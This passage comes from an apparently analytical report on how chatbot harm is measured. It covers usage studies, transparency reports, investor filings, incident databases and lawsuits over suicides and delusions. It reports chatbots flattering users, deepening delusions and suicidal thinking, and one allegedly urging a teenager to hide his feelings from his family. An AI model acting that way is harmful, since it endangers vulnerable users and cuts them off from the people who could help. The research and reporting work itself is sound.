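The exclusion of malicious users is harder to assess. Sharma and colleagues reason that Claude should not empower someone who wants to do harm, which is sensible in a study of users' autonomy. But users can also harm other people. If a man used a chatbot to write threats to his former wife, the study would exclude him and so not count the harm to her. The screen may also have removed some users who were being harmed themselves. For example, someone could easily look malicious if they asked how to get back at their neighbours after a chatbot had convinced them that the neighbours were persecuting them.

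Because the estimate relies on one product, it could be too high or too low. Coding makes up about 40% of Claude conversations but less than 5% of ChatGPT requests, and conversations about coding hardly ever receive a moderate or severe rating. If the two chatbots differed only in their share of coding, ChatGPT's rate would be about 60% higher than Claude's. But they also differ in how they respond and who uses them, and either difference could outweigh the effect of coding.

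The largest uncertainty is how much harm users don't mention in the same conversation, because the study could not count it. If one in ten people who regretted sending a message went back and told Claude, the true rate would be 0.18% of conversations, ten times the published 0.018%. Only about 0.9% of conversations had moderate or severe potential for distorted actions, so even if all of them had ended badly, the true rate would be about fifty times the published one. It could be higher only if conversations that the model rated mild or harmless also led to harm.

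A fifty-fold range is too wide for a low published rate to be reassuring. It isn't evidence of widespread harm either. Most people who never came back to complain presumably had nothing to complain about, and false flags could have inflated even the 0.018%. The study is much better at comparing personal topics than at measuring the overall rate, because most of these errors would affect relationships and health about equally.

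### Bans and referrals

Companies also publish transparency reports, which count the accounts they ban, the government requests they receive and the illegal material they refer to the authorities. These numbers are exact, but they measure enforcement rather than how much harm occurs.

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). No AI Lockout's *Public Data*, a page that collects official figures on account restrictions, lists 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million for the second. These counts probably don't track harm to users, which is unlikely to have fallen by more than a third and then doubled within a year.

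The number of bans can change this quickly because one discovery may involve many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe how Clio exposed a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines. None of the individual conversations broke the rules, but Anthropic removed the whole network. Removing a network like this would raise the number of bans without showing that a chatbot had harmed anyone it was talking to.

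Changes in detection also affect the count. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a model's ratings of how concerning each conversation was. The classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, probably because CVs are full of personal details. They also wrongly flagged discussions of combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Yet they flagged only 31% of a group of conversations involving unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Fixing the false flags would lower the count, and catching more of the role-play would raise it, even if users' behavior stayed the same.

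Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, up from 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans in the previous half-year. The ratio of reversals to appeals rose from about 3% to 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have made appealing easier and reviewed its decisions more generously.

Child-safety referrals have grown even faster. US companies send these referrals to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. OpenAI submitted 947 in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026.

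The 79-fold rise in the first of those years partly reflects a change in how much content each report covers. In 2024, the 947 reports covered 3,252 pieces of content, or more than three each. A year later, the average was about one. Measured in pieces of content, the increase was still 23-fold. OpenAI says it may also submit several reports about the same user or file, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports.

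Reports rose by 69% from 2025 to 2026. ChatGPT's weekly users went from about 700 million to more than a billion, an increase of at least 43%, so reports per user probably grew by less than a fifth.

Anthropic's figures show the effect of detection more directly. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic used hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. By the second half, it was also using classifiers. Of the 15,079 reports it submitted in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for images not previously catalogued. With hash matching alone, Anthropic might not have made those 2,018 reports, even though users would have uploaded the same images.

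Such reports are important for protecting children, but they mostly cover what users did. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes users who upload illegal images or try to get the model to write sexual stories about minors. If a chatbot's flattery leads someone to end their marriage, that person has broken no rule and won't appear in enforcement data. The abuse recorded in a transparency report could therefore fall while this kind of harm grew, or rise while it shrank.

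### Warnings to investors

Companies listed on US stock markets must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability if the disclosure is misleading. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these disclosures include the harms that AI systems actually cause.

Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Two language models sorted the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information, and agreed closely with human coders on samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. The researchers checked whether those filings mentioned the same type of risk as the incident.

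| Company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed the risk type before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Disclosed it only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Disclosed it only beforehand | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never disclosed it | 950 | 50.0% |

Counting half as disclosed is generous, because a warning about a general type of risk can qualify. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues count the incident as covered because filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned of the same general type of risk before and after it. An investor who read those filings would not have learned about the student. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, fewer than 2%.

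Coverage depended heavily on the kind of harm. Filings disclosed the risk types of 67% of system failures, a category that includes false answers, security flaws and unreliable performance, but only 2% of harms to social systems, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. To test whether differences in how much each company discloses could explain this gap, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed 29% of the social harms beforehand, compared with 1% in the real data.

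Allmendinger and colleagues think companies warn about harms that may cost them money. A driver injured by a faulty system can sue its maker, but no particular person can sue over a less trustworthy news environment. They observed the warnings but not the costs, so they can't rule out that some companies hid financially important risks. Still, their explanation fits the contrast well.

Companies disclose some of the diffuse harms linked to chatbots more than others. False or misleading information, which would include a wrong answer about pensions, is among the better-covered risks, with fewer than half of such incidents undisclosed. A general warning that a product may be inaccurate is easy to write and may help in court. Overreliance and unsafe use, which are closer to the harms in long personal conversations, were disclosed less often, with 55 to 64% of incidents undisclosed. Much of the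 disclosure in that category came from Tesla, which warns about its driver-assistance features. Alphabet, Meta and Snap left the corresponding risks of their chatbots largely undisclosed.

The share of incidents that went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, mostly because large companies began to list more kinds of AI risk after ChatGPT appeared. Few of these additions described an actual event. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning to name the product, feature or harm involved.

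The study left out OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private companies without such filings. This is its largest gap and the most important one here. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the US regulator. Because the incidents came from databases built largely on news coverage, the researchers could test disclosure only for harms that someone had already noticed.

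### What the law requires companies to report

Most of the duties that apply to chatbot companies in the United States and the European Union were written for other purposes, and all of them let companies keep a good deal unpublished.

| Law | When a company must report | Who receives the report | What stays unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Regularly, if it is registered with the regulator and the risk matters to investors | The public | How often harm occurs, and harms that cost the company little |
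| US child-protection law | When it learns of apparent child sexual abuse material | NCMEC, then the police | The individual reports |
| EU Digital Services Act | Periodically, for services within its scope | The public | Harm that involved no illegal or prohibited content |
| EU AI Act | After a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | National authorities | The incident reports |

The child-protection law requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it, which is another reason the totals depend on how hard companies look. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers its detection systems, action against accounts and blocking of web addresses in search results. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* introduces a similar document for all of 2025. These reports cover content moderation and were not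 designed to record whether a conversation left someone worse off.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of harm, but Allmendinger and colleagues point out that providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, not the public. A death linked to a general-purpose chatbot would trigger that duty only if the system counted as high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

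None of these four duties requires a company to publish a count, or even an estimate, of the users its chatbot has harmed. OpenAI published its figures on distress voluntarily, and so did Anthropic with its figures on disempowerment. Either company could stop releasing them or change the definitions, and a competitor that publishes nothing will look no worse than they do.

### Letting outsiders look

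In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of its usage data: a lab at Stanford University, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes this as probably the first time that outsiders have run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. Each group wrote questions, Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations, and the group received the resulting categories and counts.

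In an early result, the Stanford researchers found that people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. They had expected people to do most of this work themselves. Legal and financial questions were especially likely to be consequential, so mistakes in these ordinary conversations could matter a lot. But people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it, which gives them a chance to catch errors. Claude made all of these judgments, however, and it may have counted too many tasks as consequential because it was asked to look for serious consequences.

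Anthropic could review the groups' work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out advice on evading its rules, and to check accuracy. It could not block a finding for being embarrassing. Before handing over the results, it edited or removed less than 5% of the categories in each study, mostly ones that described how users had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers why it made these changes.

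But Anthropic chose the groups, partly because it already knew and trusted them. Nobody outside the company could read the conversations, which made mistakes hard to find. The researchers tried out their questions on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's users have, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on the Claude data. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude. Anthropic may well have been right, but the Oxford group could not check.

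The pilot also could not fill the gaps that matter most for measuring harm. Each study drew its own sample from a period in April and May 2026, so nobody could follow a user for a year or ask what had happened after a conversation. Wider access may even mean losing some detail. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published categories and failed, but they linked one category to a popular open-source program. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will protect users better but hide more rare cases.

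Anthropic found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, and it has not decided how far to expand it. Researchers can collect some of the missing information without Anthropic's permission. Users donated chat histories stretching over three years to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, and researchers who collect such histories can ask the donors how things turned out. Donors are volunteers, so their answers can't give a rate for all users, but they could show how often donors suffered a loss after a conversation that looked fine in the transcript, a figure no developer has yet published.

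## Whether incident databases exaggerate dramatic harms

Editors of incident databases start with a harm that somebody has reported and trace it back to the chatbot. This avoids the main weakness of developers' data, which show the conversation but not its result. Researchers who use donated chat histories also have to find out what happened afterwards. But nobody knows how many harms similar to those in the databases went unreported.

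An incident database could exaggerate dramatic harms by counting the same death several times, by including deaths a chatbot did not contribute to, or by leaving out so many lesser harms that the dramatic ones look typical. It could also miss most dramatic harms, and so understate how many occur even while overstating their share of all harms.

### How three databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people who send in articles. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and that most of them came across the incidents while reading the news. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that most submitters had sent only one report while a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most active were current or former editors. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what these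 few people happen to read.

Editors then decide whether an article describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to attach later articles, lawsuits and official inquiries to the existing record. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with one to 58 reports per incident. Counting reports instead of incidents would have given a total about five times as high and counted the most widely reported cases dozens of times.

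The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model checks about 1,000 AI-related groups a day and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and merges any that match.

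But the monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A death reported in April could appear as three incidents if it leads to a lawsuit in August and a trial the following year.

The third collection is the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risks and later became a public resource, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Anyone can submit a case for review. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC expresses particular interest in demonstrable harm and in cases where a lack of transparency contributed to a backlash, so public controversy can help a case get in.

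All three collections rely mainly on the news, so their agreement about which harms are common is only weak evidence that those harms are common. The OECD's monitor holds about six times as many incidents as the AIID, partly because it searches more widely and partly because it contains more duplicates.

### What fills the AI Incident Database

Conversations with chatbots account for a small part of what editors add to the AIID. Two editions of *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sort new incidents by theme, the first covering the 109 added from February to April 2026 and the second the 148 added from May to July.

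| Theme | February–April | May–July | Share of all 257 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 | 19% |
| Political manipulation | 16 | 25 | 16% |
| Errors in legal and other formal documents | 10 | 19 | 11% |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 | 10% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 | 9% |
| Synthetic sexual images | 11 | 12 | 9% |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dependence | 9 | 11 | 8% |
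| Everything else | 22 | 24 | 18% |

The database as a whole has a similar slant. MIT researchers publish a language-model classification of its incidents. About half are classified as intentional, and the most common purpose of the AI system is generating deepfake video. Victims of deepfake scams usually never talked to a chatbot, so most of these records provide little evidence about harm from conversation.

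The chatbot cases are mostly grave. At least nine of the 11 from May to July involve a killing, an attack, threats, a suicide or a suicide attempt. The previous batch was more varied and includes a report that a chatbot inside the Chinese app WeChat insulted a user who wanted help with code. The insult can't have done much damage, but it was odd enough to make the news. An error such as an out-of-date pension address is less likely to be reported because it is neither grave nor odd.

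Editors' searches also affect the totals. Kosovo accounts for at least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July, more than the whole chatbot group. Atherton says that reports of manipulated media around an election there led him to look more closely at local coverage and then work backwards. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The warning applies to chatbots too, since Atherton names previously reported chatbot harms as another cluster. Five consecutively numbered records link ChatGPT to killings or attacks between February 2025 and April 2026. The numbering suggests that an editor processed them as a batch. If so, a graph of new records would show a spike in violence when the records were added, rather than when the attacks happened.

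The AIID's rules also keep most small harms out. Atherton and McGregor require a specific event or traceable episode, with harm that goes beyond "ordinary friction". They treat a wrong answer that nobody relied on as a product error or an "issue", their term for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. A study that reports a pattern without identifiable cases also counts as an issue. An outage that draws thousands of complaints is an incident only if it has serious consequences.

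These rules make sense for documenting traceable events. But diffuse harm, by definition, has no single event to report, so its near-absence from the AIID is not evidence that it is uncommon.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before a database records it as an incident. Two cases from Atherton's list of early 2026 additions show that some harms pass these filters much more easily than others.

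One case is the suicide of a Colorado man in November 2025. A lawsuit filed two months later alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced and romanticised his suicidal thoughts. The other case concerns a user who customised ChatGPT as a "boyfriend" and reportedly spent more than 20 hours a week with it. The user described intense grief when its context window reset and the chatbot lost track of their earlier conversation.

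1. Detection: the harm occurs and somebody can notice it. Nobody overlooks a death. Dependence has no first day, and 20 hours a week with a pleasant companion may feel like a hobby.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises that AI played a part. A family can do so only if they think of looking at the chats and can open the account. A dependent user may put their isolation down to shyness or a new job.
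3. Recording: somebody creates a record, and it survives. A death leaves official papers and perhaps the chats. The dependent user's chats may survive as well, but they look like affectionate conversation, and probably no doctor has written anything down.
4. Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches someone who reports it. The Colorado case reached the public through a court, while other families keep quiet out of grief or shame. The story of the "boyfriend" came out under a pseudonym, and a less unusual attachment would have interested few reporters.
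5. Capture: the database picks up the report. The AIID's editors added the suicide within about six months. They dated the case of dependence to January 2025 and added it more than a year later.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident. A death plainly does. The user's grief at each reset gave editors something like an event, but a person who simply saw less and less of their friends would not.

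The filters multiply. The next table uses invented pass rates, each of which applies only to cases that got through the filters before it.

| Filter | Suicide | Slowly growing dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 20% |
| Attribution | 40% | 25% |
| Recording | 80% | 50% |
| Disclosure and reporting | 25% | 2% |
| Capture | 75% | 50% |
| Scope | 100% | 40% |
| All six | 6% | 0.01% |

On these figures, 100 suicides would produce six records, and 10,000 cases of dependence would produce one. The database would contain six times as many deaths as cases of dependence, even though dependence was actually 100 times as common. It would also omit 94 of the 100 deaths.

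Nobody knows the real pass rates, and small errors in estimating them multiply. If each of the six guesses were double the true rate, the final rate would be 64 times too high. The number of records is therefore no basis for estimating the number of harms.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose a widely reported lawsuit prompts more families to check a dead relative's chats, and the share of chatbot-related suicides that are recorded as such rises from 40% to 80%. The recorded number would double even if the number of deaths stayed the same.

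### Four million conversations and a handful of cases

The self-harm example described earlier shows how much a database can differ from an estimate based on use. In that example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated chatbots' bad responses to US users in 2024 and 2025.

The researchers searched the OECD's monitor for entries involving chatbots, content generation and serious harm in the United States, and found eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were duplicates or articles about chatbots and suicide in general. Removing these left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, so nearly all of the almost tenfold rise in the raw count came from extra coverage.

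The AIID needed less cleaning. A language model found two matching records in it for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were reports about general patterns. The model also estimated how many people or conversations each record covered. Its estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Two of the general reports caused almost the whole increase. One was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. In the total, this statistic about distress looked like at least a five-thousandfold rise in harm.

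Mengesha and colleagues used the databases only to set a minimum. For their main estimate, they combined figures on use in four steps.

1. They collected estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users, from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were in the United States.
2. They scaled these up to all chatbots according to OpenAI's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start of the period and 243 million at the end.
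3. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, the share OpenAI reported for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. They assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% from October. The result was 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

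The rate per conversation therefore fell to about 56% of its earlier level. The researchers call this "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm.

They are fairly cautious about the result. They ran a simulation that allowed for an error of up to a factor of two in each estimate of bad responses and 1.5 in each estimate of exposure. The trend was mitigating in 59% of runs and too uncertain to classify in 32%. The rate rose in the other 10%.

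### Where the estimate is weak

The result depends mostly on the fourth step. The researchers calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by an assumed failure rate, so dividing by the number of conversations just returns an average of the assumed rates. The fall from 60% to a third therefore reflects OpenAI's test results, and none of it comes from the incidents in the databases.

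Those results came from deliberately hard conversations, which OpenAI says don't represent average traffic. If chatbots fail a tenth as often in real conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million. The rate would still fall to 0.56 of its earlier level, because an error by the same factor in both years cancels out. Mengesha and colleagues therefore rely on trends more than totals.

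The error cancels only if real conversations improved as much as the difficult ones. Some evidence supports this for the last step, from August to October 2025. The assumed failure rate fell by 60%, and OpenAI estimated that faulty replies about suicide and self-harm in real traffic had fallen by 65%.

The bigger drop, from 60% to 20%, came in August, when GPT‑5 replaced GPT‑4o as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's evidence suggests a smaller change. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired replies from the October version of GPT‑5 than from GPT‑4o, whereas the assumed rates imply 87% fewer.

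Keeping the 60% for GPT‑4o and applying the clinicians' 52% reduction from August onwards gives a total of about 5 million bad responses for 2025, and the rate falls to about 0.7 of its earlier level. The rate still improves, but by much less, and the estimated number of failures doubles.

The other steps affect the totals more. OpenAI measured the 0.15% in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to every month since January 2024 and to every company's chatbot. The figure also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out people who sought help with vaguer thoughts of suicide. Including them would raise the exposure estimate, perhaps considerably. Mengesha and colleagues add that the figures combine teenagers with adults and general chatbots with companion apps, which may have quite different rates.

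### Dividing incidents by use

Dividing the number of recorded incidents by the amount of use skips these steps. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, tried this for advanced AI in general. Its incident index combines AIID incidents, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and its usage index combines users, messages, computation and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index roughly doubled each year while the usage index grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by more than 80% over the period.

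This could mean that AI became much safer per use, or that newspapers have limited space. If editors ran ten stories a year about chatbot suicides no matter how many there were, a tenfold rise in use would cut the ratio by 90% without any change in safety. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that attention to AI can raise the AIID's count and familiarity can lower it, and they suspect that growing underreporting has the much larger effect.

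The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. This approach is safer because it describes what journalists paid attention to, which the monitor measures quite directly.

### What reaches the record about children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined three incident databases to find the most common AI harms to children. They collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed, or credibly might have harmed, someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AIID. Two researchers coded each incident for one main harm to the individual child, and agreed well enough to support tentative conclusions.

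The largest category, with 475 incidents, was harm to dignity, identity and how others see the child. Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation made up 447 of those incidents. Psychological harm came next with 409, followed by loss of autonomy with 135 and physical harm with 85.

One of the study's examples is a group of Spanish pupils who used an app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates who had never used it. Such cases are serious, and easy to report because they involve images, victims and often a police inquiry. But they are not evidence of how talking with a chatbot affects the user.

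Jiao and colleagues warn against reading their ranking as evidence that sexualisation outweighs growing dependence or subtle persuasion, because dependence and persuasion "accumulate privately and rarely generate a discrete reportable event". The incidents they studied did include some slow harm. Compulsive use was the most common type of psychological harm, with 79 incidents compared with 69 for self-harm. But the study covers all kinds of AI, including social media feeds, so the compulsive-use incidents aren't necessarily cases of dependence on a chatbot.

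The coding also hides some slow harm. In one incident, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a persona on Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. Each incident could have only one main harm to the individual, so the researchers recorded this one as loss of life. The dependence that preceded the death appears only in a separate field for what went wrong, as overreliance or misleadingly human-like design.

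That field lists overreliance or human-like design as the main failure in 146 incidents, only 49 of which count as psychological harm. Counting the same incidents by outcome would therefore support the view that the danger lies in rare catastrophes, while counting them by failure would give more support to the view that it lies in long, personal use.

### What a database can show without a representative sample

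Defenders of incident databases accept most of this. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers that a lack of records doesn't show a lack of incidents, and that counts can't be treated as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure. They defend the databases by arguing that some useful conclusions don't depend on a representative sample.

An incident database can provide a lower bound on the number of people harmed. If six of the people it lists were harmed in ways that a chatbot contributed to, the true total is at least six, however the editors found them. This is enough to refute a claim that such harm never happens, but not a claim that it is rare, because six recorded cases could represent 100 actual cases if 6% reach the database, or 1,000 if 0.6% do.

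The lower bound holds only if the cases are genuine. The AIID contains allegations, and its editors don't try to settle whether each one is true. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, but they have to rely on published sources, and in a disputed suicide the full chats may be under seal. The number of records is therefore a minimum for public allegations, and only the true ones count towards a minimum for harm.

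Mengesha and colleagues, including Sean McGregor, who started the AIID, reply that underreporting is so widespread that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound. This seems right for individual deaths, since the count would be too high only if a few mistaken attributions outnumbered all the cases that never became public. The argument doesn't justify the figure of 10,014 or more for 2025, which came largely from a statistic about people in distress.

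The bound currently has little practical effect. In the self-harm simulation, it rules out only totals below the number of cases in the databases, and the main estimate is in the millions. The bound would matter more if companies or hospitals had to report cases. Mengesha and colleagues concede that for harms as private as self-harm, researchers need surveys and company data instead.

A database can also reveal how a harm comes about, and one well-documented case can be enough for that. Jiao and colleagues point out that in the Character.AI case, the relationship as a whole could end in harm even if no single message crossed a safety threshold. A developer who checks messages one at a time can learn from this case that the check has a gap, regardless of how many such deaths there are. Usage studies that drop small groups of conversations would probably never reveal that gap.

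Richards and colleagues note that news reports usually lack the technical detail a developer would need to avoid repeating a failure. The AIID has tried to fill this gap by collecting responses from the companies involved, but only 48 of the 962 incidents had one. Incidents often drew little or no formal response when a large technology company had both built and operated the system. Richards and colleagues therefore think the database is more useful for studying how companies and lawmakers react to harm than for diagnosing what went wrong.

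Researchers can also use a database to learn which mechanisms to count elsewhere. The record of the "boyfriend" shows that a person can grieve when a chatbot loses its memory of them, but not how many people are so attached. Sharma and colleagues rated attachment as severe in about one in 1,200 conversations with Claude. Some of those users may be content, but the researchers could not interview them to find out.

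## What lawsuits and users' chat logs show about how severe harms begin

Lawsuits and the chat histories that users give to researchers can show the course of events from the first conversation to the injury, which usage studies and incident databases mostly leave out. Severe harms that begin in unusual situations, such as a psychotic episode already under way, have little to do with how most people use chatbots. But if severe harms grow out of ordinary uses such as homework help and career advice, the line between rare and everyday harm is less distinct, because someone who now uses a chatbot in ordinary ways could later be severely harmed.

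The beginning of a harm could mean the day someone first opened the app, the day the conversations turned dangerous, or the start of an illness or unhappiness that came years before either. The two sides in a lawsuit tend to choose different starting points.

### The lawsuits up to December 2026

In October 2024, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, two American legal groups, filed the first of these suits over a death. The defendants were Character.AI, its founders and Google. By November 2025, the two groups had six suits pending against Character.AI, according to their petition in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several such suits, including the first, without disclosing the terms.

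The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the two groups filed seven more suits on one day that November. Four concern people who died, aged 17 to 48. In the other three, adults allege that ChatGPT made them delusional. In February 2026 a judge combined these eight cases and four later ones into a coordinated proceeding. By December it had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

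The number of suits almost tripled in ten months, but injuries may not have increased at the same rate. California generally gives people two years to sue over an injury or a death, and the two groups were already investigating dozens of other possible claims when they wrote their petition. Many of the suits filed in 2026 may therefore concern harm done in 2025.

The petition also makes the cases look more alike than they may be. It attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people, including Adam Raine, whose parents mainly describe dependence and encouragement to die. The lawyers had a reason to stress similarities, because a court will coordinate cases only if they share important questions of fact or law. The Raines, who by then had a different law firm, opposed the petition, and OpenAI supported it.

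A settlement ends a case before a court decides what happened. The family gets money sooner and avoids a trial, and the company avoids a ruling on whether its product caused the death. Everyone else has only the complaint and the company's denial. Companies may also prefer to settle the cases they are most likely to lose, which would make the suits that reach a verdict an unrepresentative sample of those filed.

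### Adam Raine's seven months

The Raine case has the fullest public record of how use began and what changed. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* says that in September 2024 Adam started using ChatGPT "as millions of other teens use ...", mainly for difficult schoolwork. Fortune (2025) reports that he also used it for other everyday tasks, such as preparing for his driving test.

According to his parents, the boy soon told ChatGPT that he feared he had a mental illness, and in December he told it about his suicidal thoughts. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day with it. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". His parents allege that when he considered letting his family discover how he felt, ChatGPT urged him to keep his feelings between himself and the chatbot. He died on 11 April 2025.

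*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. If the flags began in December, they averaged about 20 a week, so some weeks must have had many more than 20.

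How alarming this looked to OpenAI would have depended on its threshold for acting. The system scored 181 of the messages above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. At a 90% threshold, Adam's account would have produced only one or two alerts a week, though a few months of those should still have stood out. The parents also allege that the system rated the self-harm risk of the last image he uploaded at 0%, despite months of earlier conversations that made its meaning plain. If so, the system could detect a dangerous message but didn't use earlier conversations to interpret new ones.

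The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This figure is harder to interpret because it doesn't separate harmful replies from those that mention suicide while urging someone to get help, such as by calling a suicide hotline. OpenAI counts more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT directed him to seek help.

OpenAI's account begins earlier, with risk factors it described to the court. According to Bloomberg Law, these included recurring suicidal thoughts. Both accounts could be true, since he could have been vulnerable for years and still have opened ChatGPT to do his homework. The main dispute is whether he would have died without his later conversations with ChatGPT, and neither starting point settles that.

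Each side also has a legal reason for its choice. In California, a plaintiff can prove that a product's design is defective by showing that the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or foreseeable way. Homework is plainly such a use, so the parents benefit from beginning there, while OpenAI benefits from beginning with an illness it didn't cause.

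### Other ways in

Other plaintiffs describe quite different beginnings. The table gives their allegations, which no court had tested when they filed them.

| Person | What they wanted from ChatGPT | What allegedly followed |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | Help with schoolwork | Dependence, then suicide |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | To better himself | Despairing philosophical conversations, then suicide |
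| Mariah Hill | To communicate with a loved one who had died | Psychosis |
| Garrett Works | A reliable source of information | Psychosis |
| Man with bipolar disorder | To share delusions he already had | Deeper delusions and a suicide attempt |
| Woman with epilepsy | A schedule for reducing her medication | Death |
| Pastor in Florida | Health advice | Delayed treatment and a blood clot in the lungs |

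The accounts of Habib, Hill and Works come from a press release by their lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026). Works wanted reliable information, which is one of the most ordinary reasons to use a chatbot. Hill hoped to reach a dead relative, which is a more unusual reason, though grief itself is common. The lawyers say that the conversations with Hill and Works lasted several months and that both are now recovering.

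Mathias Habib's case does not fit the pattern of heavy use well. His father speaks of "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months", whereas Adam Raine allegedly spent hours a day with it. The lawyers describe Mathias as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness and say the police found no family or emotional cause. If these accounts are right, a fairly small amount of conversation contributed to the death of someone whom screening for mental illness would not have identified. But teenagers often hide their distress, and the police may not have learned everything he told a chatbot or a friend.

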